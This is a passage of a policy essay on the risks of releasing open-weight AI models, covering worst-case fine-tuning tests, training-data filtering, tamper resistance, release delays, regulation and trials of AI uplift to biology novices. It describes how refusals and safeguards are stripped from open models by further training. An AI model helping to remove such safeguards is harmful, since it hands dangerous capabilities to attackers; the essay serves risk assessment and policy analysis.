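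These reasons explain the behavior of existing criminals better than that of newcomers. Someone with no skill has no established method to give up, and may start with exploits if an AI agent makes them easy. The comparison of resources is also less reassuring for a small hospital or town council than for a large company. A surge in reported flaws in October is poor evidence for either side. Defenders have to find flaws before they can repair them, so the number would rise even if attackers got no help from AI.

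In mid-November Lambert wrote that no popular Chinese open-weight model had yet driven a major hack, but that such a hack was "a matter of when, not if". Lambert expects serious harm but still opposes restrictions, arguing that they would be easy to impose and their effects hard to undo. In Lambert's view, they would concentrate power in a few companies, shrink safety research and slow innovation. The same objection, that the effects are hard to undo, is made to open release, because nobody can recall released weights. The two cases are not quite equal, since a government can lift a ban, but research groups and companies that disappear during a ban may not come back when it ends.

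### How much a lack of evidence proves

The lack of proof that open models are harmful does not show that they are harmless. Kapoor and colleagues note that marginal risk may be low today but could rise as models and defences change. The RAND and OpenAI results should be read with similar care, because a study that finds no significant difference between two groups may have had too few participants to detect one.

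A quiet period after a release is less reassuring when the feared harm would be rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone initially sees a 50% chance that a release is harmless and a 50% chance that it will cause an average of one epidemic every ten years. Even if the second view is right, there is a 74% chance of no epidemic in the first three years. After three quiet years, this person should still put the chance that the release is dangerous at 43%.

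A quiet period is stronger evidence against frequent harms. If the feared effect were ten major break-ins a year, three months without one would reduce the same 50% probability to 8%. That calculation assumes investigators can always tell when an attacker used an open model. If they could tell in only one case out of ten, the probability would fall only to 44%. Since private use leaves no record with the developer, a quiet period is weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a hosted chatbot.

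Supporters of openness reasonably reply that a demand for proof of safety can never be met. If the possibility of unseen harm were enough to justify a ban, governments could forbid almost any technology, including closed models. Evidence of actual harm must also carry some weight, because otherwise the debate would rest entirely on imagined cases.

Advocates of open release have a harder time applying their own standard of evidence to the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the economic gains from openness are largely undocumented. Lambert finds them very hard to measure because the most valuable uses run on companies' private computers. Both sides are therefore asking the public to weigh poorly measured benefits against poorly measured risks. It makes sense to ask whether wrongly releasing a model would be worse than wrongly restricting it, and the answer may well differ between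 a model that helps people find software flaws and one that could help them start an epidemic.

### What the US government has decided

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. Kapoor and colleagues published their paper while the agency was collecting answers to more than 50 questions. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk and advised against restrictions for the time being, because the evidence did not show that they were justified, or that they would never be. The agency recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and prepare to act if the risks grew.

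The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which left the decision to publish with developers and called for a supportive environment for open models. The export controls of June 2026 applied to closed models. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), officials were still debating later that month how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while disputes in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk slowed preparations for AI-assisted attacks. Open models also had powerful supporters in the industry. Willison (2026), in *Oxide and Friends*, mentions public letters that July about open weights and American leadership in AI, which almost every big name in the field had signed.

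General support for open models does not protect the Chinese ones. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), recorded around the start of December, Lambert thought that a single cyberattack would be enough for them to lose their place in the US market, and that cutting them off would be bad policy. Doing so would at least hurt American users less than before, because Amazon had just published Ergo, which Lambert put six months behind the best closed models, while earlier American open-weight models had trailed by eight or nine.

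## The case for release under conditions

Some people would let developers keep publishing model weights, provided they first check whether a model could give serious help with mass harm and make that help as hard to extract as they can. They agree with supporters of closed models that a release is permanent, and with supporters of open models that most models add little danger. Both claims can be true if a few models are far more dangerous than the rest, in which case developers have to identify those few before publishing them.

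Since 2025, developers have attacked their own models before release, left dangerous material out of training and delayed publication. Such measures can be worthwhile even if they are imperfect, but their effects have to last once strangers have the weights. That rules out much of what protects a hosted chatbot. A company can screen requests with a separate program, for example, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that people who run a model themselves can trivially disable such a program.

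### Testing the worst version of a model

A developer that tests just the model it plans to publish learns only how it behaves for people who don't alter it. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers also tried to find out what a capable attacker could turn it into. They trained the larger of its two versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker would have skilled staff and millions of dollars for computing, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

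The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. It then complied with nearly all dangerous requests, without losing general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 problems, most of them from hacking competitions. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and for biology they also compared them with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

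| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | One point better on a test of tacit knowledge, worse on OpenAI's other tests, about equal on average in outside tests | Worse on the competition problems; neither completed a simulated network without hints |
| Open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin; 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 in the outside tests | No comparison |

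The special training barely improved the model's hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve three quarters of the professional-level problems. An attacker could make that many tries on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention doing so on a live network.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and it had placed o3 below that level. The most dangerous version of gpt-oss was at most about as capable as o3, and other open models were nearly as capable, so the researchers judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

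The comparisons have two weaknesses with opposite effects. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. In biology, however, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, reasoning that an attacker might get round o3's safeguards. If those safeguards stopped many people, an equally capable open model would give those people help they could not get from o3, and the comparison would not show this. In terms of the earlier formula, the researchers compared p1, the chance of success with full help, and left out s, the share of attackers who get that help.

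### A baseline that keeps rising

OpenAI assessed the risk of gpt-oss partly by comparing it with models its rivals had already released. If every developer does the same, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed, so Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Moonshot uses a different baseline. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot also described the model as still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). This rule allows open models to reach any level of danger as long as closed models reached it a little earlier.

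The rule also treats a closed model with safeguards the same as an open one without them. K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations and had given the public a version with cybersecurity safeguards. Moonshot could therefore follow its own rule and still give everyone an ability that Anthropic had restricted.

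A fixed ceiling on the ability of published models, whatever other developers had released, would avoid the problem, but it makes more sense as a rule for the whole industry than for one company. A company that holds back a model after a rival has published a stronger one gives up the benefits of release and prevents very little harm.

Someone would also have to decide how to measure the ceiling. In July 2026 the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in building exploits. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives K3 a score of 32.2% on the same benchmark because that score credits partial progress. K3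 would have counted as harmless under a ceiling based on completed attacks, but might have been kept closed under one based on partial progress.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Nobody can extract knowledge that a model never acquired. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a developer could protect an open-weight model by removing text related to biological threats from its training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant material.

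Models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous knowledge resisted later attempts to teach it to them more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. *Open Technical Problems* adds that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

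Filtering also removed many harmless documents, which is hard to avoid when dangerous ones are rare. If one document in a thousand is dangerous, a filter that catches 99% of the dangerous documents but wrongly removes 1% of the harmless ones will discard about ten harmless documents for every dangerous one. Some of those harmless documents would probably cover related subjects such as ordinary virology, where a vaccine researcher might want help.

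OpenAI had less success. It filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several biological collections. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing requests, and did the same with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biological data had not been halved. The two models then did about equally well in biology. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because halving the data is a much weaker measure than trying to remove all of it, and a large model may learn most of a subject from half of the available text.

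The review concludes that filtering can work but that the results may depend on how developers do it. The effect appears to last when they remove a whole field of science or engineering, but to be small when they remove a narrow scientific topic or try to change a general habit such as rudeness. Five of the review's authors also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so they were partly assessing their own method.

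It is also unclear how well filtering works on much larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. A developer may not discover that the filter failed until the end of a long and expensive training run.

Even a perfectly filtered model can still read dangerous material after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use such information when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Browsing was also one of the main reasons gpt-oss improved in biology. A novice with a filtered model and an internet connection could therefore recover some of what the developer left out. The filtered model might be worse at telling good sources from bad, the skill that participants in the Boston experiment lacked, but this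 is a guess.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model and in a different subject. While training K3.1 Pro, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept ordinary programming.

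Moonshot then measured the effect by asking the model to build exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the published version solved 81.0%. The published version still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3.

The number of failures doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can try again. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. The filtered model would then solve 89% of the tasks in four attempts and 94% in five. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and extra attempts help less with the hardest ones. Still, someone running the model privately might offset much of the filtering with a little more computing time.

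K3.1 Pro was also a poor candidate for filtering because it was built by training Kimi K3 further. Filtering the later stages could not remove what K3 had already learned. A developer that filtered from the beginning, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might achieve more.

Filtering training data will probably do less to prevent misuse in cybersecurity than in biology. Much dangerous biology consists of specialised facts, which a model is unlikely to work out from texts about other things. Breaking into software draws on the skills of a good programmer, such as reading unfamiliar code, predicting what it will do and correcting a failed attempt. Removing everything that teaches those skills would leave a model that is no longer useful for programming.

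OpenAI's 2025 study also supports this explanation. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss specifically to hack, it hardly improved, and most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Removing security training in 2026 made only a modest difference. GLM-5.3's unplanned gains in building exploits came as Z.ai extended the model's later training, which included practice on security tasks. General skill seems to account for much of a model's ability to hack, although no one has yet tried training a model of this size without any security material from the start.

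### Weights that resist alteration

Developers can also try to train a model so that later changes do not bring out dangerous abilities. *Open Technical Problems* treats this as unsolved and states that, with enough data and further training, people can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make this too burdensome. Tse and colleagues report that training a model on common, harmless data can also weaken its refusals unintentionally.

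How much it helps to make safeguards more expensive to remove depends on whether people share the altered model. Gopal and colleagues paid about $200 to remove the safeguards from Llama 2. If a new method of protecting models raised that cost to $200,000, almost everyone who would have paid $200 would give up, but if one well-funded group paid and posted the result, the rest could download it for free. A state's hackers would probably keep their copy to themselves, whereas someone who objects on principle to models refusing requests would want to share it. People have already published thousands of text models altered specifically to disable safeguards, according to the review.

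A model that resisted alteration for six months would still give defenders that time to prepare, much as restricting access does. But the developer cannot know in advance how long the protection will last, because testers can only show that the model withstood the methods they tried, and people outside the company have as long as they like to find another.

In their 2025 study, Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals before evaluating the model, so their results did not depend on this protection. They expected this approach to stop working eventually. If progress continued, they wrote, even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level, and developers would then need new methods for safe release, such as preventing users from training a model for certain tasks. The review's evidence suggests that those methods are not ready.

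### Z.ai's short delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, Z.ai's partner on the risk framework, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the weights appeared on 25 August, eleven days after the announcement.

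During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also announced a programme to check open-source software for flaws, and said on a new website that its GLM models had found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. These steps were useful, but the partners had only a short head start, whereas defenders with Mythos Preview had had about five months.

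Z.ai had promised security assessments, but the model card released with the weights gives GLM-5.3's scores on hacking tests and no results from a safety evaluation. Z.ai also announced an approximate release date before it had finished testing, which suggests that it did not expect the results to change its plans. Delaying a release for testing is most useful if a bad result would stop it.

Z.ai said it planned to screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. These safeguards could work only on its own service, not on downloaded copies of the model, and Axios reported that Z.ai admitted it would be unable to control how people modified or used the weights. Z.ai had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and downloaded copies come with that training, but Anthropic's analysts found in September that GLM-5.3 lacked meaningful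 safeguards.

A developer can learn more from a delay if it first offers the model to the public as a hosted service and watches for misuse. *Open Technical Problems* recommends more work on such staged releases. Moonshot's schedule for K3.1 Pro resembled a staged release, since people could use the hosted model for about a week and a half before the weights came out. But anyone who was seriously planning misuse and knew the weights were coming had good reason to wait for them, so a trial period with little visible misuse reveals more about careless users than about determined ones.

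### Deciding whom to guard against

Developers disagree about what a novice is, so Zhang proposes that they describe the possible attacker before testing, using six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. This resembles the plan that medical researchers register before a trial, which makes it harder to choose a convenient interpretation of the results afterwards.

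A model might be of no practical use to one attacker and save another a year of work. The first might be someone who has taken an introductory biology course, works alone from home and will give up after three months. The second might be a group of four with a trained microbiologist, a rented laboratory and two years to work. If a company reported only that its model gave "no significant uplift", readers could not tell which of the two attackers the finding applied to.

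An attacker could download a copy of an open model that someone else has altered, so a realistic profile of the attacker also has to include that person's skills. That would explain why Wallace and colleagues imagined highly skilled attackers, even though OpenAI's "High" level in biology concerns help for novices.

Tse and colleagues want developers of the most capable open models to set stricter limits than those of closed models, because they can do so little after release. Under the earlier formula, if society will accept 5 extra successes in 1,000 attempts and a closed model's safeguards turn away half of the attackers, full help from the model may raise an attacker's chance of success by up to one percentage point. For an open model that everyone can run, the limit is half a point. If the closed model's safeguards turned away 90% of attackers, the open model's limit would be ten times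 as strict as the closed one's. An increase of half a point is also much harder to detect in a trial than a larger one.

People who favour conditions disagree about what a developer should do when tests are inconclusive. One rule would let developers publish a model unless they find a dangerous ability, and another would require them to show first that it is safe. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot prove safety. The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced states to develop weapons of mass destruction. A company with an open model of similar ability could publish it under the first rule but not the second.

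The right choice depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 95% of harmless ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 2.3%. In the earlier example, publishing brought a benefit of 50 units if the model was harmless and a loss of 250 if it was dangerous. With those values, publishing the model after it passes has an expected value of about 43 units. If the danger were an epidemic with a loss of 10,000 units, the expected value would be about −180, which would justify withholding the model despite the same test result. A developer might therefore reasonably demand proof of safety in biology but not in most other subjects.

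### What the law requires

Developers have adopted most of these conditions voluntarily. Zhang found in June 2026 that governments dealing with misuse of the most capable models had mostly required transparency about risks and seldom prescribed technical measures. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks. A company that makes the required disclosures can release the weights of a very capable model and still comply with the law.

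The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that it classes as posing "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. These developers must test their models and reduce the risks they find, whether or not they publish the weights. This comes close to a condition on open release, although the Act sets no level of biological or hacking ability above which publication is illegal.

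Other rules were still under discussion in late 2026. In October China proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Chinese developers publish weights for anyone to download, so the effect on them would depend on whether the final rules treat publication as an export and cover general-purpose models. In the United States, Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

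A law that applies only after an open model's release comes too late to fully reverse it, as does a developer's change of mind. The AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a company withdraw or recall a model, which could be effective against a hosted service. But Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 has shown more than 410,000 downloads in a single month, and no regulator could retrieve all of those copies.

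## Whether chatbots help novices with dangerous biology

Much of the argument over releasing models is about whether one could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Researchers can't test that directly, so they measure how much models help novices (the "uplift") on harmless tasks that need similar knowledge or skill. Novices with AI do far better than those without it when the work is on a computer. The largest laboratory trial showed a modest benefit at most, but it used models from mid-2025, and newer ones would probably help more.

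### Plans on paper

The first studies tested knowledge and planning. In 2023, Soice and colleagues at MIT had students with no scientific training spend an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The students got a good deal of relevant information, but nobody repeated the exercise with an ordinary search engine.

In 2024, studies by OpenAI and RAND found that AI gave no significant advantage over web search. At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. At RAND, Mouton and colleagues asked people to write attack plans, and the plans written with AI were still too flawed to be likely to work. Some of the participants with AI also met refusals because their models had the normal safeguards, whereas OpenAI gave its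 participants a version that refused less.

Anthropic got a different result in 2025 from trials with roughly ten people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices using Claude 3.7 and later Claude 4 did notably better at planning how to obtain a biological weapon. Partly because of this result, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including filters on dangerous requests. The evidence was thin, since one or two unusually able people can change the result in a group that small, and even the best plan in the Claude 3.7 trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

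### Eight weeks at the bench

All of these studies tested only written answers. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, made an early attempt to measure uplift in practical work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The pilot had ten participants and found no significant difference between the groups.

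The nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates. About half studied biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or both AI and the internet. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

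The five tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and their only training was in safety, plus four hours on general AI use. They had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

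Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

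AI made no significant difference to completion. The second row shows a gap in AI's favour on growing cells. If AI had no effect on that task, a gap that large in its favour would appear by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Among people who attended regularly, the figure was 2.5%, but Hong and colleagues made many such comparisons, which raised the chance that one would look significant by luck. Still, the people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

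When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling DNA. The steps came in sequence, so a group that was ahead at one step would tend to be ahead at the next, which makes this weaker evidence of a benefit than 21 independent results would be. It does suggest that AI helped people get started, and someone with more than eight weeks might turn an early lead into a finished project.

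### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people finished the core tasks, far fewer than Hong and colleagues had planned for, based on expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions of the result from 30 people with a strong record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

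If 27% of such novices could finish with AI, the chance of four or fewer of 77 finishing would be about one in a million. The trial therefore rules out an effect as large as the typical forecaster expected, at least for mid-2025 models under these conditions.

The trial by Hong and colleagues can't rule out that AI doubled the completion rate. If the true rates were 4% without AI and 8% with it, the AI group in a trial of this size would still have no more completions than the other group nearly one time in five. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their 95% interval for the ratio of the completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI being a serious hindrance and with it raising completion from 6.6% to about 17%.

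The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model so that the many successes on the easier tasks could inform the estimate. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had fixed beforehand, but it is probably the best single estimate from the trial. In the invented project described earlier, making the practical work 1.4 times as likely to succeed would raise the overall chance of success from 1% to 1.4%, and a factor of 2.62 would raise it to 2.6%.

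The trial was easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not require anyone to combine them into a single project. Participants also did not need to hide their work. But they had at most 156 hours in total, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help, while someone planning an attack might have a year and an accomplice.

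The result changed the forecasters' views only slightly. Parry and colleagues had also asked them for the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected 7% of participants with AI to complete the tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. If the repeat instead showed 25% completion with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. In their view, a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, presumably because most of the other obstacles would remain. These estimates are opinions, and the same forecasters had just overestimated how much AI could help novices.

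### Tests on a screen

Many experts expected a larger effect because models were doing well on written tests. The best known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC introduced in April 2025 (Chow, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*). Its questions describe practical problems in virology, and test-takers must pick out every correct statement from a list. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

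Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at the AI company Scale AI and at SecureBio, used this test and seven others to measure how much models help novices. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. Someone guessing at random would get a question with four statements right about 6% of the time, so the people without AI may have been doing little more than guessing. Expert virologists scored 22.2%. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. (The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so an expert with a model might have beaten both.)

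Over all the tests, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), though these figures are best read as ratios of odds. Accuracy itself was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, objects that 17% is still low and that nobody did any laboratory work. The objection is fair, but an answer marked wrong on the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the tests used, may still contain much that is right, because the test gives no credit for an answer with a single mistake.

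Ten people without a scientific background did most of the written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Each person's results with AI could therefore be compared with their own results without it, but the findings depend on only ten people, and the order was fixed in advance rather than random. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical training and some programming experience, did the longer computer tasks. They were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and most did one task.

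AI did not help novices on a long exercise in designing virology work. They scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of what AI could have added. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake. Even so, the result suggests that much of AI's benefit on other tests came from finding the right information, and that this benefit is smaller for people who already have it.

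Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. Many participants would have done better by submitting the model's answer unchanged. They may have ignored good advice, asked poor questions or chosen badly when two models disagreed. However, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

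Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. They conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because the participants were answering test questions, and a company's filters might respond differently to someone who openly wanted to hurt people.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports a similar result on a task closer to real laboratory planning, in which non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set as those with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, but the increase in probability is smaller than the increase in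 odds. If 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% succeeded with AI, which is less than three times as many.

Transformer also quotes AISI's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. Readers can learn little about uplift from this without the success rate of a group that had no AI. In Active Site's trial, for example, more than half of the people without AI grew cells.

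### Tacit knowledge or bad advice

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) treats the Active Site and Scale AI studies as measuring different things, which is the simplest way to reconcile them. A test on a screen ends once someone has the right answer, but at the bench that person still has to carry it out by hand, notice when something looks wrong and work out why. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what a technique looks like. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

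This fits the long-standing view that tacit knowledge is a major barrier to making biological weapons. SecureBio's scientists think the barrier is much lower than people assume. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that "tacit knowledge" covers very different skills, some of which anyone can learn quickly.

| Skill | How long it takes to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
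|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a set of instructions in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting instructions to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are a real obstacle, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic ones. They cite, as evidence that ordinary people can learn these, teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, an international contest in engineering living things.

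However, iGEM contestants work in teams and have experienced people to ask, while a lone attacker would have neither. Active Site's results support both sides to some extent. Growing cells depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye, and far more novices managed it than Hong and colleagues had expected, even without AI. But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks. Since 156 hours is only about four weeks of full-time work, some of those who didn't might have needed more practice rather than years of training.

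A later review of the trial's records suggests that poor advice was also part of the problem. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), researchers at SecureBio and RAND compared participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA assembly task because its first step, choosing materials, could be done entirely on a computer.

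Sixty of the 77 people with AI requested materials. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, but many had asked for several options, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used a wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and then done as well as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The true number would probably be lower, because people who made the right choice may also have been better at the practical work. Even so, the low success rate doesn't seem to reflect hand skills alone. Models had given wrong advice on the kind of problem where a computer should be most useful, and novices had no way of knowing it was wrong. Participants in the Boston experiment with Llama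 2 had the same difficulty two years earlier.

How people used the models may explain some of the rest. A photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. In an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's organisers points out that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it. Some participants in the Scale AI study had experience of testing models, which may have helped them. But in Active Site's trial, participants who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so practice at writing requests is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

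### Newer models and people with more training

If wrong advice held novices back in 2025, they should do better as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several important mistakes and handled badly written requests better. The researchers expect that future trials could show more uplift. SecureBio helped create the Virology Capabilities Test and has warned about AI and biology for years, so its scientists are not neutral, but their prediction is easy to check by repeating the trial.

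AI agents can also take over some of the computer work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that carry out parts of biological design themselves, whereas earlier models could only explain how to use the tools. A novice would need to understand less about the choices that so many people in the trial could not get right.

Practical judgement still appears to be a weakness of the newer models. In September 2026, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics and had them choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which came from what the laboratory had actually decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next step. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show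 that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not. (A laboratory's own decision isn't always the only sensible one, so 41% may be a little harsh.)

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, gives another reason not to rely on the older tests. Many of them use charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, whereas ordinary laboratory work produces failed experiments, unclear pictures and conflicting results. A novice who sent a model a photograph of a failed experiment would be giving it this messier kind of evidence.

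Anthropic tested a later closed model, Claude Mythos 5, with people who had more training. In its biological trial, five teams worked on a catastrophic scenario using a version of the model without safeguards. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations specialist and an expert AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but less on obtaining and producing the agent. Every team's plan still had critical gaps. The uplift findings are the teams' own impressions and provide little evidence about novices.

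In a separate exercise on protecting crops from a disease, Anthropic paired six biologists with AI experts for 16 hours. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant disease specialists. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The model seems to have made up for missing specialist knowledge in people who already knew biology. Anthropic noticed the same pattern in its chemical tests, where people with more expertise benefited more from the model.

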